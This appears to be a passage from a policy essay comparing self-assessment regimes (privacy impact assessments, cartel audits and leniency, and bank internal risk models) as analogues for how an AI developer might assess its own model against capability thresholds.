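England's Test and Trace programme asked people with Covid-19 for their own details and those of people they had been in contact with. The health department launched it on 28 May 2020 without a DPIA. According to Computer Weekly's *Test and Trace programme unlawful, admits government*, the department admitted this only after the Open Rights Group, a privacy campaign, threatened to take it to court. The group's *Demand privacy protections for Test & Trace* says the group stepped in because the regulator was not doing its job.

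The government said in its defence that there was no evidence of anyone using the data unlawfully, according to HuffPost UK's *England's Coronavirus Test And Trace Programme 'Breaks Data Protection Law', Campaigners Warn*. That is weak reassurance. Writing a DPIA would have forced the department to work out who could see the data and how it would notice misuse, though the DPIA would not itself have caught any.

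A missing DPIA is the easiest failure for an outsider to establish, because the organisation either has one or it doesn't. Showing that an existing DPIA is inadequate is much harder.

### Facial recognition in South Wales

South Wales Police used cameras and software to compare the faces of people in crowds with a watchlist. Edward Bridges, who said the system had scanned him twice, challenged this in court. One of his arguments was that the force's DPIA failed to meet a UK provision that applies the Article 35 duty to law enforcement. He lost at first. The lower court thought the force's documentation "just about passed muster", according to *Key points from the Bridges facial recognition appeal*, a post on the legal blog Panopticon.

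In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the Court of Appeal disagreed with the lower court about the same DPIA. It accepted that the police had thought about privacy and had explained how the system worked, and it called some of the criticisms unjustified. But the police had assumed that their use of the system respected the right to privacy. The court held that it did not, because officers had too much discretion over whom to put on the watchlist and where to point the cameras. The DPIA therefore had not properly assessed the risks or the measures needed to address them.

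So the DPIA failed because of a mistaken premise, and the police could have rated every listed risk carefully without discovering the mistake. The court's only remedy was a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully.

The judges also considered whether the software was biased, though under equality law rather than as part of the challenge to the DPIA. An officer had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false, 124 for men and 84 for women. He concluded that he had seen no bias. The court pointed out that he could not know whether the software was biased, because the police had deleted the data on everyone who walked past without triggering an alert.

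The officer's figures could mean that the system wrongly flagged men at a higher rate than women, or the reverse. If 10,000 men and 10,000 women had walked past, it would have wrongly flagged 1.24 percent of the men and 0.84 percent of the women. If 20,000 men and 5,000 women had walked past, the rates would have been 0.62 percent for men and 1.68 percent for women, nearly three times as high.

The software's manufacturer would not disclose its training data in detail, for commercial reasons. The Court of Appeal found this understandable but held that it did not excuse the police, who had never tried to satisfy themselves, directly or through independent testing, that the software had no unacceptable bias. To comply, a police force may therefore have to persuade its supplier to share information or choose another supplier.

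### A customer that assessed its supplier

The Dutch government had more bargaining power. In 2018 its justice ministry, negotiating for about 300,000 government workstations, hired the consultancy Privacy Company to carry out a DPIA of Microsoft Office. Privacy Company's *Impact assessment shows privacy risks Microsoft Office ProPlus Enterprise* reports that Office was sending Microsoft data about what individual employees did, with no public documentation of this. The data could include the sentences around a word that someone had looked up in the online spelling checker. Office recorded between 23,000 and 25,000 types of event, compared with at most 1,200 in Windows 10.

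Privacy Company identified eight high risks. Users could not inspect the data stream because Microsoft had encoded it, and Microsoft supplied the count of event types, so even a large and determined customer depended on the developer for some facts. But the customer asked questions that Microsoft had not answered in public, and had no sales to lose by asking them.

Microsoft began making changes while the consultants were still writing their assessment. It developed settings to reduce the data flow and promised a tool for viewing the data. By May 2019 it had agreed to new contract terms that gave the government the right to audit it, and repeat inspections followed. According to Privacy Company's *New DPIA on Microsoft Office and Windows software*, follow-up assessments showed that Microsoft had dealt with all eight risks in the desktop version.

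Privacy Company's *Assessment MS Office 365 Web & apps* describes six high risks in the web and mobile versions, where Microsoft had not yet made the same improvements. An AI developer's assessment could similarly go out of date if the company tested one version of a model and then released it with different tools.

The Dutch have since repeated the exercise for Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, and found four high risks in December 2024. By September 2025 Microsoft had reduced all four, leaving two medium and nine low risks, according to Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025). Smaller customers can hardly negotiate like this, but Microsoft offers public bodies that use Copilot a template, *Build Your Own Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025). It saves work, but a customer who starts from the supplier's form is less likely to ask questions the supplier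 would rather not answer.

### Learning or paperwork

In *Data protection impact assessments* (2017), Reuben Binns described the duty as a form of "meta-regulation", in which the regulator supervises how firms regulate themselves. A regulator can't know every firm's systems, so it requires firms to examine their own. If this works, firms find problems while they can still fix them cheaply, and the regulator learns from the difficult cases that firms bring to it.

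The law professor Ari Waldman is more pessimistic. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020), he argued that much privacy compliance is symbolic. Companies produce policies, assessments and audit trails, and regulators and courts come to treat these as compliance, whether or not they protect anyone. He drew on the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who had seen this happen with workplace discrimination law.

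Snap's first four DPIAs look like the paperwork Waldman describes. The fifth came with real improvements, as Binns would hope, but only after the regulator had threatened to shut the feature down in the UK. The Dutch assessments are better evidence that a DPIA can change a product, though they don't show that a firm would learn as much from assessing itself. In a June 2026 position paper, *GDPR*, La villa numeris complained that organisations tend to carry out DPIAs where the law does not require them. If they do, the motive sounds more like self-protection than curiosity, but the paper is advocacy and doesn't establish how common the practice is.

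Systematic research on how organisations carry out privacy assessments in practice is limited. Iwaya and colleagues, in *Privacy impact assessments in the wild* (2024), reviewed 45 studies. Only four were quantitative, and many of the 28 qualitative studies they appraised had methodological weaknesses. The four cases here became public through a regulator, a threatened lawsuit, a court case and an unusually powerful customer, so nobody can infer from them how good an ordinary DPIA is.

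Better evidence would include dated drafts and design records. If Binns is right, these should show products changing between the first draft and the launch, for reasons that appear in the DPIA. Waldman's view implies that the design will usually be settled before anyone starts writing. Researchers could also compare the ratings with what happened later. If risks that firms rated as low don't cause fewer breaches and complaints than risks they rated as medium, the ratings contain little information.

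### Changes to the duty

This research may soon become easier. In March 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted a common DPIA template for public consultation. Comments closed in June, and the EDPB plans for every national regulator to adopt the final version or make its own template compatible. A common form would make DPIAs easier to compare, though organisations might also find it easier to fill in without thinking.

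The European Commission has proposed larger changes in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law published in November 2025. These include common DPIA templates, which the EU's data protection bodies welcomed, according to SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus*. The Commission also wants to replace the national lists with one EU list of uses that need a DPIA and another of uses that do not.

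The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. It would keep the current definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), and so would not narrow the duty to assess risks by changing that definition. The European Parliament still had no position four days later (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*).

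If the single lists become law, some uses of data will start or stop needing a DPIA in some countries, while the requirement stays the same in others. Researchers could then compare breaches and complaints in both groups of countries before and after the change. This would test whether DPIAs prevent harm more directly than individual cases can.

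## Competition law: internal audits and rewards for confessing

A DPIA describes a plan that a firm is willing to defend to a regulator. Competition law also covers conduct that the people involved usually know is illegal and try to hide. In a cartel, rival firms secretly fix prices, divide up customers, or rig bids by deciding in advance who will win a contract. When firms assess themselves, they therefore judge whether their open agreements with other firms are lawful and also search for secret agreements their employees may have made.

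### Judging one's own agreements

EU law prohibits agreements that restrict competition but makes an exception for some that do more good than harm. For example, two rival truck makers may agree to develop a battery together, even if this restricts competition between them, as long as the agreement meets four conditions. It must improve products or the way firms make them, give customers a fair share of the benefit, contain only restrictions that the project needs, and leave real competition in the market.

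Before May 2004, truck makers who wanted to rely on this exception had to notify the European Commission, the only body that could grant it. Regulation 1/2003 abolished that system, so the truck makers now apply the four conditions themselves, usually with a lawyer's help, and go ahead. If someone later shows that the agreement restricts competition, they have to prove that it met the conditions. If they can't, the Commission can fine them up to 10 percent of their turnover. In 2013 the EU's highest court held, in a case involving the freight company Schenker, that a firm that honestly relied on a lawyer's bad advice can still be fined.

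Under the old system, the Commission received far more notifications than it could decide, and it closed most of them with informal letters. Ending notification let it move staff to investigating secret cartels, which companies do not notify. The Commission lost little useful information by making the change. In its 1999 white paper proposing the reform, it counted only nine decisions in 35 years that banned a notified agreement nobody had complained about.

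Firms could no longer be certain their agreements were legal, and the Commission no longer saw agreements that drew no complaints. If the truck makers interpret "fair share" too generously in their own favor, no one may check their reasoning for years. The Commission limits this problem with block exemptions, which automatically approve common kinds of agreement that stay within set limits. Competitors doing research together, for example, generally qualify only if their combined market share is at most 25 percent. The truck makers can still argue about how to define the market, but they have less freedom than Alder had in interpreting "well below".

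### What an internal audit looks for

An audit for secret agreements usually starts in the parts of a business where collusion would be easiest, such as those with few competitors, similar products and regular tenders. Lawyers interview sales staff about how they set prices and when they meet rivals. They search emails, chat messages, diaries and expense claims for contacts with competitors, then check whether the dates of those contacts match the dates of price rises and bids.

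Auditors can also run statistical screens for prices that would be odd in a competitive market. Suppose three firms usually bid for road repairs, and an ordinary tender draws bids of $10.0 million, $10.3 million and $10.7 million. In a rigged tender, two of the firms bid high on purpose, and the bids might be $11.5 million, $12.4 million and $12.5 million. The gap between the winner and the runner-up grows from $0.3 million to $0.9 million, while the gap between the two losers shrinks from $0.4 million to $0.1 million. Other screens flag prices that hardly move. Rosa Abrantes-Metz and colleagues found in 2006 that when a cartel selling frozen perch to the US military collapsed, the average price fell by 16 percent and the standard deviation of prices more than tripled.

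A screen can only raise suspicion, since a firm may also bid high because it is busy and doesn't much want the job. An internal auditor is further limited because the firm has full records of only its own bids and costs.

These methods work best on people who are careless or don't realise that they are breaking the law. An audit may well catch a regional manager who swaps price plans with a rival at a trade fair, or a contract that illegally fixes a retailer's prices. It is much less likely to catch directors who meet in hotels and use private phones. Powers says in *Deputy Assistant Attorney General Richard Powers Delivers Remarks* that the US Justice Department has prosecuted executives at the highest levels of their companies. In the 1990s, a vice chairman of Archer Daniels Midland, an American agricultural company, went to prison for fixing the price of lysine, an animal feed additive.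 The FBI had secretly filmed the cartel's meetings with an insider's help. An internal auditor would have had no such films, and would have been investigating people with power over the audit. Accountants face the same problem when managers override financial controls.

Heavier fines may also lead firms to hide more. Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) modelled offenders who spend more on concealment as penalties rise, and found that higher fines could then lead a cartel to overcharge its customers more. Firms rarely publish what their audits find, so competition law has no equivalent of the 72 percent figure for financial controls.

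### Reasons not to look

An audit that finds a cartel also creates a record of it. Competition authorities can seize the report, and customers who overpaid may be able to use it in court.

Legal privilege keeps communications with a lawyer confidential, but in Commission investigations it covers only independent lawyers. The Court of Justice of the European Union held this in *Akzo Nobel Chemicals Ltd v Commission* (2010). The case arose after Commission officials searching premises in the UK in 2003 copied two emails between a managing director and an in-house lawyer at the chemicals company Akzo Nobel. The lawyer belonged to the Dutch bar and coordinated the company's compliance with competition law. The court reasoned that an employee, whatever their professional ethics, cannot ignore the employer's commercial strategy. The same reasoning would apply to the biologists on Alder's staff.

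A firm can hire outside lawyers to do the audit instead. But the court also requires the lawyers' communications to be connected with the client's rights of defence, so a routine audit with no case in prospect may have a weaker claim to privilege. National authorities follow their own rules, some of which protect communications with in-house lawyers, according to WilmerHale's *No legal privilege in EU competition law investigations for in-house lawyers*. When a firm commissions an audit, it may not know which authority's rules will apply.

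An audit that finds a cartel also forces managers to choose between reporting it, ending it quietly in the hope that nobody finds out, and knowingly continuing it. Before the audit, they can truthfully say that they knew of no cartel. Managers who declared weak financial controls effective could similarly plead ignorance after a restatement.

### Credit for compliance programmes

Governments could offset these costs by being more lenient with firms that search seriously. Before 2019, the US Justice Department refused to do this in cartel cases, according to Latham & Watkins' *Antitrust Division Updated Guidance on Evaluating Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024). Since then, prosecutors have been able to take a good compliance programme into account when they decide on charges and recommend sentences. Their guidance starts with three questions: whether the programme covered antitrust crimes,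 whether it detected the offence and helped the firm report it promptly, and how far senior managers were involved. Prosecutors then look at details such as the firm's risk assessment, training, auditing, reporting channels and discipline.

In November 2024 the Department revised the guidance. According to Baker McKenzie's *DOJ Antitrust Division updates guidance regarding evaluation of corporate compliance programs* (2024), firms should now involve compliance staff when they deploy AI, use data analytics in their monitoring, and have a policy on disappearing messages. Prosecutors will also ask about pricing software. Competing landlords, for instance, could all feed confidential rents into the same program and follow its recommendations. Their rents might rise together without any landlord contacting another, so an auditor who searched only their emails would find no sign of coordination.

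The European Commission tells companies in its 2012 guide, *Compliance Matters*, that having a compliance programme will not reduce a fine. It argues that a programme that failed to prevent a cartel didn't work, and that a firm whose programme uncovers a cartel can already earn immunity by reporting it.

The Commission's policy is harder to exploit, because a firm cannot earn a discount with training videos and a thick manual, the kind of symbolic compliance that Waldman described in privacy law. But a firm that audits itself, finds a cartel, and reports it a day after a rival does gets the same treatment as one that never looked. Fines also don't seem to make every firm search thoroughly. Of the 510 firms that the Commission fined for cartels between 1998 and 2014, 89 were multiple offenders, according to FREE Policy Briefs' *Repeat Offenders*. Some of them may have belonged to several cartels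 at once, rather than offending again after a fine.

### Why a cartel member confesses

Leniency means immunity or a reduced penalty for a firm that reports its own part in a cartel. The US Justice Department has offered it since 1978, but at first officials could refuse it, and a firm could not apply once an investigation had begun, as Sauvagnat explains in *Prosecution and Leniency Programs* (2010). In 1993 the Department guaranteed immunity to the first firm to report a cartel that was not yet under investigation, and allowed some leniency after an investigation had begun. A year later it added protection for individuals. Rhône-Poulenc confessed to its part in a vitamins cartel in 1999 and paid no fine in the United States, while two other members, Hoffmann-La Roche and BASF, paid $500 million and $225 million.

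Suppose two cement makers, North and South, have a cartel. Continuing it would earn each of them another $40 million. If convicted, each would be fined $100 million. The authorities have a 30 percent chance of convicting them without a confession, so if both stay silent, each expects to gain $10 million ($40 million minus 30 percent of $100 million).

If one of the two firms confesses, the cartel ends at once and the authorities convict both. The firm that confessed pays nothing, and the other pays the full fine. If both rush to confess, each has an even chance of confessing first.

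| | South stays silent | South confesses |
|---|---|---|
| North stays silent | Each gains $10 million | North loses $100 million; South loses nothing |
| North confesses | North loses nothing; South loses $100 million | Each loses $50 million on average |

If North were certain that South would stay silent, North would stay silent too, since $10 million is better than nothing. But if South is going to confess, North does better by trying to confess first. Let q be the probability that South confesses. In millions of dollars, silence is then worth 10(1 − q) − 100q to North and confessing is worth −50q, so confessing is better whenever q is greater than 1/6.

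South makes the same calculation about North, and each knows the other is making it. A small doubt can therefore make both confess, although both would have preferred silence. Without leniency, a firm that confessed would pay $100 million itself, so neither would have reason to fear that the other would confess.

The risk of ordinary detection still matters. If it were 5 percent instead of 30, North would stay silent unless it thought South was at least 41 percent likely to confess. Harrington and Chang (2015), in *When Can We Expect a Corporate Leniency Program to Result in Fewer*, argue that few firms will apply for leniency if the authorities seldom catch cartels in other ways. Powers says that leniency depends on severe penalties, fear of detection and predictable rules. Firms can somewhat overestimate the risk of detection because they don't know how much evidence the authorities have.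 In Sauvagnat's model, an authority can win confessions by opening an investigation that it knows would otherwise find nothing.

Real firms are often slower to confess than this example suggests. Leslie Marx and colleagues estimated in 2015 that 80 to 90 percent of leniency applications to the Justice Department came after it had opened an investigation. In *Delays in Leniency Application*, Zhou and Gartner studied 16 years of European decisions and found that firms often apply long after their cartel has collapsed. So most firms probably confess because they fear being caught, rather than because a routine audit has found something.

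One American rule does give firms a strong reason to audit themselves. If a firm already being prosecuted for one cartel reports a second, it gets immunity for the second and a lower fine for the first. In 2003 a Justice Department official said about half of the department's international cartel investigations had begun with evidence from an investigation of a separate market.

### Whether the 1993 programme worked

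Researchers cannot count the cartels that remain secret, so they have to infer how many there are from the ones that come to light. A large number of confessions therefore does not prove that firms are forming fewer cartels.

An immediate jump in cartel discoveries after leniency is introduced suggests better detection, and a later fall below the old level suggests deterrence. Suppose that 100 cartels are active, and that each year 20 more form and the authorities catch 20. If leniency raises the annual detection rate from 20 to 30 percent, they catch 30 in the first year. Discoveries then drift back towards 20 a year because there are fewer cartels left to catch. If leniency also deters firms, so that only 12 cartels form each year, discoveries eventually fall to 12.

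In *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, Miller (2009) applied a more sophisticated model of this kind to 222 American cartel indictments from 1985 to 2005. Discoveries jumped after the 1993 reform and then quickly fell, a pattern he found consistent with both better detection and more deterrence. The jump remained after he controlled for the state of the economy, the Justice Department's antitrust budget and the size of fines.

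His evidence on deterrence is the weaker of the two, because discoveries would also fall if the remaining cartels had become better at hiding. The model also assumes that discovered cartels resemble undiscovered ones, as Lapenta points out in *The future of leniency programmes* (2023), a background paper for the OECD.

*Price-Fixing Hits Home* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2015), a longer study, found more mixed results. It covered 524 cartels that the Justice Department prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, 247 of which had enough data for statistical analysis. The stronger leniency policy had no significant effect on whether cartels broke up, but it had some association with fewer cartels forming.

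In Europe, cartel discoveries also rose after the Commission introduced leniency in 1996, then later declined. Borrell, García and colleagues (2019), in *25 Years of Leniency Programs*, see this pattern as evidence of deterrence. But an earlier study that Sauvagnat cites found no clear deterrent effect from the 1996 version, which did not guarantee full immunity to the first firm to confess. The Commission added that guarantee in 2002. In the cement example, each firm would have less to gain from confessing first without the guarantee, and so less reason to fear that the other would confess.

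### Why applications fell

Leniency applications in OECD countries fell by 58 percent between 2015 and 2021, according to Lapenta. The pandemic can't fully explain the drop, because applications had already fallen a good deal by 2019. They then rose to 383 in 2023, the most since 2016, but fell by 20 percent in 2024 (OECD, 2025). The OECD's yearly changes, which exclude the United States, imply that applications in 2024 were still more than a third below their 2015 level.

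Firms and their lawyers often blame private lawsuits for the fall in applications. Immunity from fines does not stop customers from claiming damages, and a firm that has confessed is easy to sue. Suppose North and South would each owe customers $15 million if the authorities convicted them, whether or not they had confessed. North would then stay silent unless it thought South at least 29 percent likely to confess, up from 17 percent. For this reason, some countries limit the damages a confessing firm has to pay. But applications also fell in the United States, which had not recently changed its rules on private lawsuits, so damages explain at most part of the fall.

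Lapenta doubts the more optimistic explanation, that leniency worked so well there are fewer cartels to report, citing research that suggests the share of cartels that escape detection has stayed high and fairly stable for decades.

The authorities may also have relied too much on confessions. If their staff are busy with cases that firms bring them, fewer are left to look for cartels that no one has reported, and firms have less to fear from staying silent. Harrington and Chang show that a leniency programme could therefore increase the number of cartels while still attracting many applications. According to the OECD, cartel investigations fell by about a third over the decade. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, since fewer applications would also lead to fewer investigations. Like a competition authority with many leniency applications, a regulator that received many voluntary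 reports of dangerous AI capabilities could not conclude from them that it was safe to stop looking.

### A secret that only one firm knows

Leniency is well suited to detecting cartels because several firms always know about the collusion. In Levenstein and Suslow's data, the average cartel had five members, and any of them could have exposed the others.

If North had committed its offence alone, only the left-hand column of the table would remain. It could gain $10 million by staying silent or nothing by confessing, so it would stay silent. A reduced penalty can still persuade a lone offender to confess, but only if the risk of detection is high enough, which here means above 40 percent. With South involved, North might confess even at a 30 percent risk if it thought there was a one-in-six chance that South would confess.

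Alder has no counterpart to South. No other company took part in its trial with novices, so none could win immunity by revealing the results. A rival might report that its own model was dangerous, and people might then ask harder questions about Tern, but the rival would have no evidence of what Alder knew.

Alder's employees would have that evidence. The Justice Department already tries to get employees to report cartels. In January 2026 it made its first whistleblower award, $1 million in a case about rigged bids for used cars, according to A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement*. Rewards like this make a cartel more expensive to run, because a firm may have to pay its staff to keep quiet. Immunity alone would do less at Alder than in a cartel, because a biologist who helped run the novice trial has committed no crime. Unlike a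 sales director who has fixed prices and may face prison, she would gain nothing from immunity, and she could still lose her job for speaking up.

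## Bank risk models: when a firm's own measurement sets its burden

Leniency would work no better on a bank that understates its risks than on Alder, because the bank has no accomplice who might confess first. But banks make losses, which supervisors can compare with the bank's predictions.

Banks have to fund part of their lending and trading with capital, which is shareholders' money rather than borrowed money, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Most banks find capital expensive and would rather hold less of it. Since the late 1990s, large banks have been able to use their own models to estimate some of the risks that determine how much capital they need, and a lower estimate means a lower requirement. This is the closest older parallel to an AI capability threshold, because in both cases the firm's own measurement determines its burden.

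### From estimate to capital requirement

The rules come from the Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors whose members write its standards into national law. Under its first agreement, in 1988, a bank needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent to an ordinary company, however risky the company was. Banks therefore had a reason to lend to the riskier of two companies, which would pay more interest and require no more capital.

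The second agreement, Basel II, tried to fix this by letting approved banks estimate each borrower's probability of default, the chance that the borrower fails to repay within the next year. A formula turns the estimate into a capital requirement. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) gives a typical German example. A bank that estimates the probability at 0.38 percent needs €5.19 of capital for each €100 of unsecured lending, and at 0.54 percent it would need €6.09. The requirement rises most steeply for safe borrowers, so a bank saves the most capital by slightly lowering estimates that are already low.

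Supervisors have to approve each model, and the bank has to check it against actual defaults every year. But the bank builds the model, and its loan officers can add their own opinions on factors such as the quality of a company's management.

The usual measure of trading risk has been value-at-risk, the loss a bank expects to exceed on only one day in 100. Under the original rules, a bank scaled this figure up to ten days and held about three times the result in capital. A bank that reported a daily figure of $50 million would have needed roughly $474 million. If it had reported $40 million instead, it would have needed $379 million.

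### Counting the bad days

If $50 million is the right figure, the bank can expect to lose more than that on about 2.5 of every 250 trading days, roughly a year. Supervisors count these days, known as exceptions, in a procedure called backtesting. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* sorts the results into three zones, and the bank multiplies its risk figure by a number that depends on the zone.

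| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | None |
| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70–1.92 | The bank has to defend its model |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | The supervisor presumes the model is wrong and may forbid its use |

Luck makes the count hard to interpret. A perfectly accurate model, whose limit holds on 99 percent of days, will still produce five or more exceptions in 10.8 percent of years. A model whose limit holds on only 97 percent of days will stay in the green zone 12.8 percent of the time, and one whose limit holds on 98 percent of days will stay there 43.9 percent of the time. If daily results follow a normal distribution, the 97 percent limit is about a fifth too low. The Basel Committee conceded in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) that no cut-off would catch all the bad models without also flagging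 many good ones, but it still preferred an imperfect test to judgement alone.

The penalty is also milder than it looks, because the Committee chose the multipliers to bring a faulty model back up to the 99 percent standard, not to punish the bank. Suppose a bank underreports its risk by a fifth and has eight exceptions. Its multiplier rises from 1.50 to 1.88, but the risk figure it multiplies is still a fifth too low, and 80 percent of 1.88 is almost exactly 1.50. The bank now holds about as much capital as accurate reporting would have required, and it keeps whatever it gained by holding less before. Extra scrutiny and the risk of losing approval to use the model are real deterrents, but the capital charge alone gives a bank little reason to be honest.

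### Trading risk when capital is scarce

A bank that is short of capital has the most to gain from this delay. It may find it easier to raise money from shareholders next year, and the understatement may never appear in the count. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested whether such banks understate their risk. They collected 497 quarterly observations from 16 large American, Canadian and European commercial banks between 2002 and 2013.

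Their test relies on the fact that a bank's exceptions should not depend on how much risk it takes or how much capital it has. A bank that doubles its bets, for example, should also double its reported limit, and still exceed it on one day in 100. But when a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. Under some simplifying assumptions, this implies that such a bank underreported its risk by about 20 percent. The link between equity and exceptions was much stronger in the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed.

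Exceptions averaged 0.09 a quarter in the calm years before the crisis and 1.52 between 2007 and 2009. The long-run average was 0.54, slightly below the 0.63 that accurate models should produce, so on its own it would have given a supervisor no cause for concern.

Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own usual record and allowed for turmoil that affected all banks in the same quarter. This rules out the simplest innocent explanations, but the crisis may have caught some banks unprepared, so that they lost capital just as their models failed. To address this, they looked at banks on either side of the line between green and amber. A bank that expects to land in amber anyway has less to lose from another exception. Among banks near the line, those likely to land in amber averaged 2.48 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.50 for those likely to stay in green.

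This second test is less convincing because only 24 observations fell in the amber group, and a bank with several recent exceptions may simply have a bad model. More tellingly, the link between low capital and later exceptions was also stronger in that group.

### German loans under two sets of rules

Germany's switch to Basel II allowed a cleaner comparison. Of the 1,603 banks that Behn and colleagues studied, 45 adopted internal models for their loans. Each of these banks moved its loan portfolios to the new system one at a time, as supervisors approved the models. For several years, a bank's own estimates therefore determined the capital requirement for some of its loans but not others, and the bank reported estimates for both.

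| Loans at the 45 banks, 2008–2012 | Estimate set the capital requirement | Estimate did not |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated probability of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Share that defaulted within a year | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

The banks' default estimates were too low for loans where they affected capital requirements and slightly too high for other loans. When two banks lent to the same company in the same year, the estimate was 22 to 29 percent lower if it counted towards capital, so differences between borrowers do not explain the gap. Behn and colleagues calculate that if the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital, or 76 percent more, for the unsecured part of the loans where the estimates counted.

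The interest rates are the best evidence that the banks knew they were understating risk. The banks charged more for the loans they reported as safer, which makes little sense unless the people setting prices did not believe those loans were safer. The researchers had to infer the rates from repayments and company accounts, and could do so for only a small share of the loans.

Banks' estimates understated defaults by about 0.8 to 1 percentage point more for loans made in the year after the rules changed than for loans made the year before. When an existing loan moved to the new system, its estimate barely changed, so banks do not seem to have marked down old loans, which supervisors would probably have noticed. They may have left unfavourable opinions out of new estimates. Or the bank whose model was most optimistic about a company may have won its business, which would produce low estimates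 unintentionally. Behn and colleagues cannot exclude this second explanation, and they do not accuse the banks of fraud. But a bank that won business by being too optimistic should have charged less interest, and the banks charged more on these loans.

Supervisors had approved all the models involved. They were checking hundreds of them, one at a time, and did not see the interest rates.

### Several banks, one borrower

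Both of these studies needed data on later outcomes, but several banks' estimates for the same borrower can be compared without waiting for a default. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared such estimates for American syndicated loans, in which a group of banks lends jointly to one company. They used confidential estimates from 15 banks on 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013. Since the borrower either defaults or does not, its probability of default should be the same whichever bank estimates it.

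The researchers compared each bank's risk estimate for a loan with the median estimate for the same loan. One bank's estimates were on average 25 percent below the median, and another's were 69 percent above it. Banks with less capital tended to report lower risk. A capital ratio one percentage point lower was associated with estimates about 0.07 percentage points lower, which is about a tenth of the median estimate of 0.7 percent.

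Plosser and Santos considered several other explanations. The errors were mostly downwards, whereas incompetence should produce errors in both directions. The pattern persisted when the researchers compared each bank with itself over time, which counts against the idea that banks relaxed about risk choose to hold little capital and also report low estimates. It was stronger for large loans, where a low estimate saves more, and for loans to private companies, about which outsiders know less. It also appeared among the banks that had arranged the loans. Those banks have less freedom to choose their loans, so the pattern is harder to explain by banks joining loans they feel unusually good about.

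The method shows which banks' estimates are low relative to the others, but not whether any estimate is accurate. If all 15 banks had lowered their estimates by the same amount, the comparison would not have detected it. Plosser and Santos also warn that once banks know someone is comparing their estimates, they may start reporting what they expect other banks to report. The estimates would then agree more closely but contain less information.

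### Losses too rare to count

Backtesting works for daily trading losses because a supervisor gets 250 results a year and expects two or three exceptions even from a good model. It works much less well for loans to very safe companies. In the safest quarter of the German loans, banks put the average probability of default at 0.06 percent, but the actual rate was 0.53 percent. Even at the higher rate, a supervisor checking a portfolio of 200 such loans would see no defaults in about one year in three. Behn and colleagues could detect the error because they pooled nearly 240,000 yearly loan records.

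The check is almost useless for rare disasters. Suppose a bank estimates its chance of a ruinous loss at one in 1,000 each year, but the true chance is one in 100. The probability of ten years without such a loss is 99 percent at the bank's estimate and 90 percent at the true rate, so a supervisor learns very little from a decade without one. At the true rate, it would take about 300 years to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one.

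Backtesting can also miss a disaster that has already happened, because it counts exceptions and ignores their size. Suppose a trade earns $1 million on 999 days out of 1,000 and loses $2 billion on the other. A limit meant to hold on 99 percent of days would show no risk of loss, and it would be accurate because the trade makes money on 99.9 percent of days. The $2 billion loss would count as one exception, and the bank would still be in the green zone.

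### A floor under the models

After the financial crisis, the Basel Committee decided to limit how far banks could lower their capital requirements by using their own models. Its 2017 reforms set minimum values for some estimates and added an output floor. According to *Basel III output floor set to bind 24% of banks*, the floor prevents a bank's modelled requirement from falling below 72.5 percent of the standard formula's result.

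Suppose two banks would each need $10 billion in capital under the standard formula, but only $6 billion under their own models. The first bank's model is accurate, but the second bank's loans are riskier than its model estimates and should require $8 billion. With the floor, both must hold $7.25 billion. The second bank's saving from its inaccurate model falls from $2 billion to $0.75 billion, but the first bank has to hold $1.25 billion more than its risks justify.

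This is the main objection to floors, and it is reasonable. A bank at the floor gains nothing by understating its risks further, but it also gains nothing by measuring them better or making safer loans of the same type. It has the same reason to prefer risky borrowers as banks had under the 1988 rules. How much this matters depends on how many accurate models the floor affects. The German evidence suggests that many low estimates were inaccurate, and Behn and colleagues see their findings as support for limiting banks' discretion.

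The floor was due to start in January 2022. The Basel Committee (2025) reported that it was in effect in around 80 percent of the 27 member jurisdictions by September 2025. The EU is phasing it in but has been considering changes. Walker (2026), in *Rewriting the output floor*, found that making the temporary relief permanent would reduce requirements the most by 2033. The UK will start on January 1, 2027 and finish phasing it in three years later, according to KPMG. The United States reissued its proposals in March 2026, and at the start of December the Federal Reserve was still preparing to finalise its rules, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

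### How far the parallel with AI goes

Like a bank, Alder chooses the method that produces its estimate, and the estimate determines how much it has to spend. The banking studies suggest that its estimates will be least reliable when an honest answer would hurt it most financially, such as when it is short of money. They also suggest looking for an equivalent of the German interest rates, a sign of what the company believes when it is not talking to a regulator. If Alder told the public that Tern was well below the experts at fixing failed experiments, while its sales staff told drug companies it was better than their own scientists, somebody should ask which claim was true.

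Unlike a bank, which saves a little with every reduction in its risk estimate, Alder saves only if Tern ends up below the threshold. A developer therefore has little reason to skew its results if its model is far from the threshold, but a strong reason if its model scores 61 percent when the experts score 62.

The parallel with banks is weakest when it comes to checking measurements against outcomes. Alder gets far fewer than the 250 results a year that a bank gets. If nobody uses Tern to make a pathogen, that could be because Tern can't help, because the filters work, or because nobody tried. Developers worry most about rare disasters, and backtesting fails for those even at banks.

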